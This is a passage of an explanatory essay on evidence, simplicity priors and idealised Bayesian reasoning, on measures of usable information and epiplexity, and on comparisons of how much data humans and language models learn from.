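The spaceship is an awkward example for titotal, though, because Einstein's theory began from the fact that gravity and acceleration can't be told apart in a closed room. Defenders of Yudkowsky's claim also point out that he never said the frames would favour general relativity over Newton's theory. They couldn't, because the two theories differ by only about one part in a billion near the Earth's surface. That is about a nanometre in a fall of one metre, while a webcam pixel covers about a millimetre,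 so the frames provide practically 0 bits of evidence for one theory over the other.

The disagreement is therefore about the prior. Under a simplicity-weighted prior, general relativity is worth considering if it takes only a few more bits to write down than its rivals. If "everything accelerates downwards" predicts the same frames and is 50 bits shorter, general relativity remains about 10^15 times less probable. Defenders reply that Einstein's equations are short for someone who knows the geometry, even though a program that solves them is long. But a complete hypothesis also has to describe the camera, the apple and the planet, and nobody has calculated these lengths. The three-frame claim is still a guess about a prior, and the proved limit neither supports that guess nor rules it out.

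Starting knowledge also matters. The humans in the story already had centuries of physics and mathematics, and evolution had shaped their brains in a world of solid objects. Yudkowsky answers that mathematicians would have invented calculus and higher-dimensional spaces without ever seeing a moving ball. He may be right about the mathematics, but the humans still relied on far more evidence than a few pictures.

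### Is there one ideal reasoner?

Yudkowsky measures learners against Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that no real computer can carry out. It considers every hypothesis a computer could represent, gives shorter ones a higher prior, and updates them all by Bayes' rule.

Richard Ngo objects in *Against strong bayesianism* (2020) that this ideal reasoner doesn't think, because it simulates every possible universe and discards those that conflict with the evidence. He compares it to an imaginary machine that looks up the best response to every situation in a giant table. The machine would always act correctly, but nobody could learn how to reason by studying it.

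Imitating one feature of an ideal reasoner does not always help a real one. An ideal Bayesian gains nothing by making predictions in advance, because it can update just as well after seeing the result. People do benefit from predicting in advance, because it stops them from making up explanations afterwards.

One reader defended the ideal by comparing it to the Carnot engine, the theoretical heat engine that no real one can beat. Thermodynamic equations don't improve a car's engine by themselves, but a good designer knows the limit they set. Another reader listed other useful idealisations, such as treating a gas as if it had infinitely many particles. Someone suggested in reply that such idealisations can be very useful, but that anyone who applies one in a new field should first show that it works there. For instance, the fastest known methods for multiplying infinitely large tables of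 numbers are useless at realistic sizes.

Bayes' rule doesn't explain how to invent a hypothesis that isn't already on the list. One reply in the discussion was that an ideal reasoner wouldn't need to invent any, since it starts with every hypothesis. That is correct, but it means that comparing people with the ideal can't show how well they come up with hypotheses, and coming up with them was a large part of Einstein's achievement.

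*Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* (2025) questions whether there is a single ideal. The usual arguments for Bayesian reasoning show that probabilities should be coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability. But two coherent reasoners can reach very different conclusions from the same evidence. For example, if a coin is either the 80-per-cent or the 20-per-cent coin from the earlier bag, eight heads in ten tosses give 12 bits of evidence in favour of the 80-per-cent coin. If both reasoners apply Bayes' rule correctly, one who started at even odds is now 99.98 per cent sure that it is the 80-per-cent coin, while one who started at a million to one against gives that a probability of 0.4 per cent.

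Another argument relies on theorems showing that, under certain conditions, some Bayesian method does at least as well as any given alternative. The essay points out that these theorems also permit absurd methods, such as giving the same estimate whatever the data. It prefers to judge a reasoner by whether it eventually reaches the truth and whether its claims made with 95 per cent confidence are right 95 per cent of the time. A coherent Bayesian with a bad prior can miss that success rate for a long time and, when there are infinitely many unknowns, may never reach the truth. Some non-Bayesian methods guarantee the stated success rate even with little data.

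In the comments, a reader asked why a prior that sums up everything someone knows would be far from the truth. The reply was that nothing guarantees it will be close. Another reader defended Bayesian reasoning as a practical guide, arguing that it narrows an enormous range of statistical methods to a much smaller set of mostly sensible ones.

Weighting hypotheses by simplicity doesn't settle the matter, because the length of a hypothesis depends on the programming language. For any two general-purpose languages, the difference in length never exceeds some fixed number of bits, which is negligible after enough data. But if a hypothesis is 100 bits longer in one language than in another, a reasoner using the first language needs 100 more bits of evidence to reach the same confidence in it.

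An evaluator can still compare learners with an ideal when the hypotheses, the prior and the probabilities of the evidence are all stated, as in the game with 16 items. Bayes' rule then gives the best possible average score under those assumptions. Nobody has agreed on such assumptions for reasoning about the laws of physics, so calling someone "40 per cent as good as an ideal reasoner" there would mean nothing.

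### Learning by computing

The ideal reasoner also has unlimited time. Suppose someone asks whether 8,633 is prime. The rules of arithmetic already determine the answer, so an ideal reasoner who knows them has no uncertainty about it. A person who sees only that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide 8,633 might reasonably put the probability that it is prime at 41 per cent, since about that share of such numbers are prime. If someone then shows that 8,633 = 89 × 97, the person's uncertainty falls from 0.98 bits to 0, even though this result already followed from the rules of arithmetic.

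The same is true of any mathematical proof. The theorem follows from the axioms, so in Shannon's sense the proof adds no information to them, yet a reader can learn a great deal from it. Shannon's measure includes everything the axioms determine, regardless of how much work it takes to derive.

Yilun Xu and colleagues offered a measure that takes this work into account in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). They start from encrypted messages, which can contain complete information about an opponent's plans and still be useless to someone who can't decrypt them. Usable information counts only what a particular set of predictors can extract:

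usable information = lowest average surprisal without the input − lowest average surprisal with it

Both terms use the best predictor in the allowed set. If the set contains every possible predictor, the result is ordinary mutual information.

Suppose the input is 0, 1, 2 or 3, all equally likely, and the task is to say whether it is odd. The input contains the full 1 bit needed. But suppose a simple learner can only split the numbers at one point and give a probability for each side. Its best split separates 0 from the rest. It is then certain that 0 is even and gives each of the others a 2/3 probability of being odd. The average surprisal falls from 1 bit to 3/4 × 0.918 = 0.689 bits, so the usable information is 0.311 bits.

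If someone first writes the numbers in binary and passes on only the last digit, the same learner can use the full bit. This processing more than triples the usable information, although processing can never increase the total amount of ordinary information. Decrypting a message also increases the usable information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies this idea to neural networks, where a complicated internal code can contain a lot of information that a simple predictor can't extract.

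The value for a single case can be negative, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes. When the input is 2, the simple learner gives "even" a probability of 1/3, down from the 1/2 it would have given without seeing the input, so the value is −0.585 bits.

Finzi and colleagues proposed a measure of learnable structure that, unlike usable information, doesn't require a stated task. Among programs that run within a set time limit, they look for the one that gives the shortest total description of the data. The total has two parts. The program's length, called epiplexity, measures structure. The average surprisal of the data under that program, called time-bounded entropy, measures what still looks random.

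Shannon entropy and time-bounded entropy differ greatly for the output of a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed, say 256 bits, into a million bits that look random. The output's Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits because the seed determines everything. But if the generator is secure, nobody without the seed can predict the output in a reasonable time, so its time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits. Its epiplexity is close to zero because there is no pattern that an observer with limited time can learn.

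Computation can also produce structure. In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues started with rows of 64 cells, each on or off. They applied a fixed rule to each row 48 times, updating every cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict the final row from the starting row.

| Rule | Progress in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
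| 15 | Quickly reached the best predictions | Low | Low |
| 30 | None | High | Close to zero |
| 54 | Slow but continuing | Medium | High |

The first row determines the last one under all three rules, so by Shannon's measure there is nothing left to learn in any of them. Rule 54 produces moving patterns that collide in regular ways, and a model without enough compute to simulate every step has to learn about those patterns instead. The same reasoning explains how AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself, could acquire megabytes of knowledge from a short list of rules. According to *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), physicists' simulations are useful for a similar reason, since they expose structure that is only implicit in the equations.

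The order of the data can matter too. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games that gave either the moves or the final position first. The total Shannon information is the same either way. Putting the final position first made the data harder to predict and gave it higher epiplexity. Models trained on that order were later much better than the others at judging which side was ahead, but about the same at chess puzzles. Epiplexity counts all the structure that a model learns, whether or not a later task needs it.

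Epiplexity is therefore a better measure of data than of learners. In another experiment with rule 54, some models could write out the intermediate rows. Once these models had enough computing power, they apparently learned to apply the short rule step by step, and the epiplexity dropped sharply. The lower value was a sign of success because the more powerful learner needed a simpler program.

### Human and machine data budgets

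People learn language from far less text than language models do. The difference is hard to express as a ratio of bits because the published figures mostly measure different things.

Zheng and Meister's survey *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* estimates that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, while the senses take in about a billion. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the 10-bit figure counts only choices that affect the outcome of a task. A fast typist produces about ten characters a second, and English has an entropy of roughly 1 bit per character, which gives 10 bits a second. Pressing a key harder doesn't count, because the text stays the same.

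In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from experiments on how much people remember that an adult's long-term memory holds about a billion bits. Mollica and Piantadosi estimated in 2019 that an English speaker has learned roughly 12.5 million bits of information about the language, or 1.5 megabytes. Most of this is about the meanings of words, and very little is about grammar.

Developers of language models usually report the amount of training text. Meta trained Llama 3 (2024) on about 15 trillion tokens, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 (2025) on about 36 trillion. Morris and colleagues found a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter in much smaller models. If that result still applies, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 would have a capacity of about 250 billion bits.

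| Figure | Size | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Human senses | 1 billion bits a second | Data coming in, most of it redundant or soon forgotten |
| Human behaviour | 10 bits a second | Choices that affect a task |
| Human long-term memory | 1 billion bits | What a person has retained |
| Knowledge of English | 12.5 million bits | What a speaker has learned about one language |
| Llama 3 training text | 15 trillion tokens | Text processed, whether or not the model learned from it |
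| Llama 3 capacity (70 billion parameters) | 250 billion bits | Random data the model could store |

Dividing these figures by one another can give meaningless results. People would learn English in two weeks if they stored the 12.5 million bits it requires at 10 bits a second, but that rate measures how fast people act, not how fast they store information. Dividing long-term memory by sensory input suggests that a lifetime of memories amounts to one second of looking around. Dividing Llama 3's capacity by its training text gives 0.017 bits per token, but that doesn't show how much it learned from each token, because the capacity is an upper limit measured with random data.

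Some ratios make sense. Dividing 12.5 million bits by 18 years gives about 1,900 bits a day, a fair estimate of how fast someone learns a language. Amounts of text can also be compared. A child typically hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13, and 15 trillion tokens is about 11 trillion English words, at least 110,000 times as many.

Even that ratio doesn't show that children learn 110,000 times as efficiently as the models, because children also see what people are talking about, can ask questions, and inherit brains shaped by evolution. The models also learn dozens of languages, computer code and far more facts than any child. A better test would teach people and models the same invented language from the same sentences, then compare how many bits each needed to predict the next word after 100 sentences, after 1,000, and so on.
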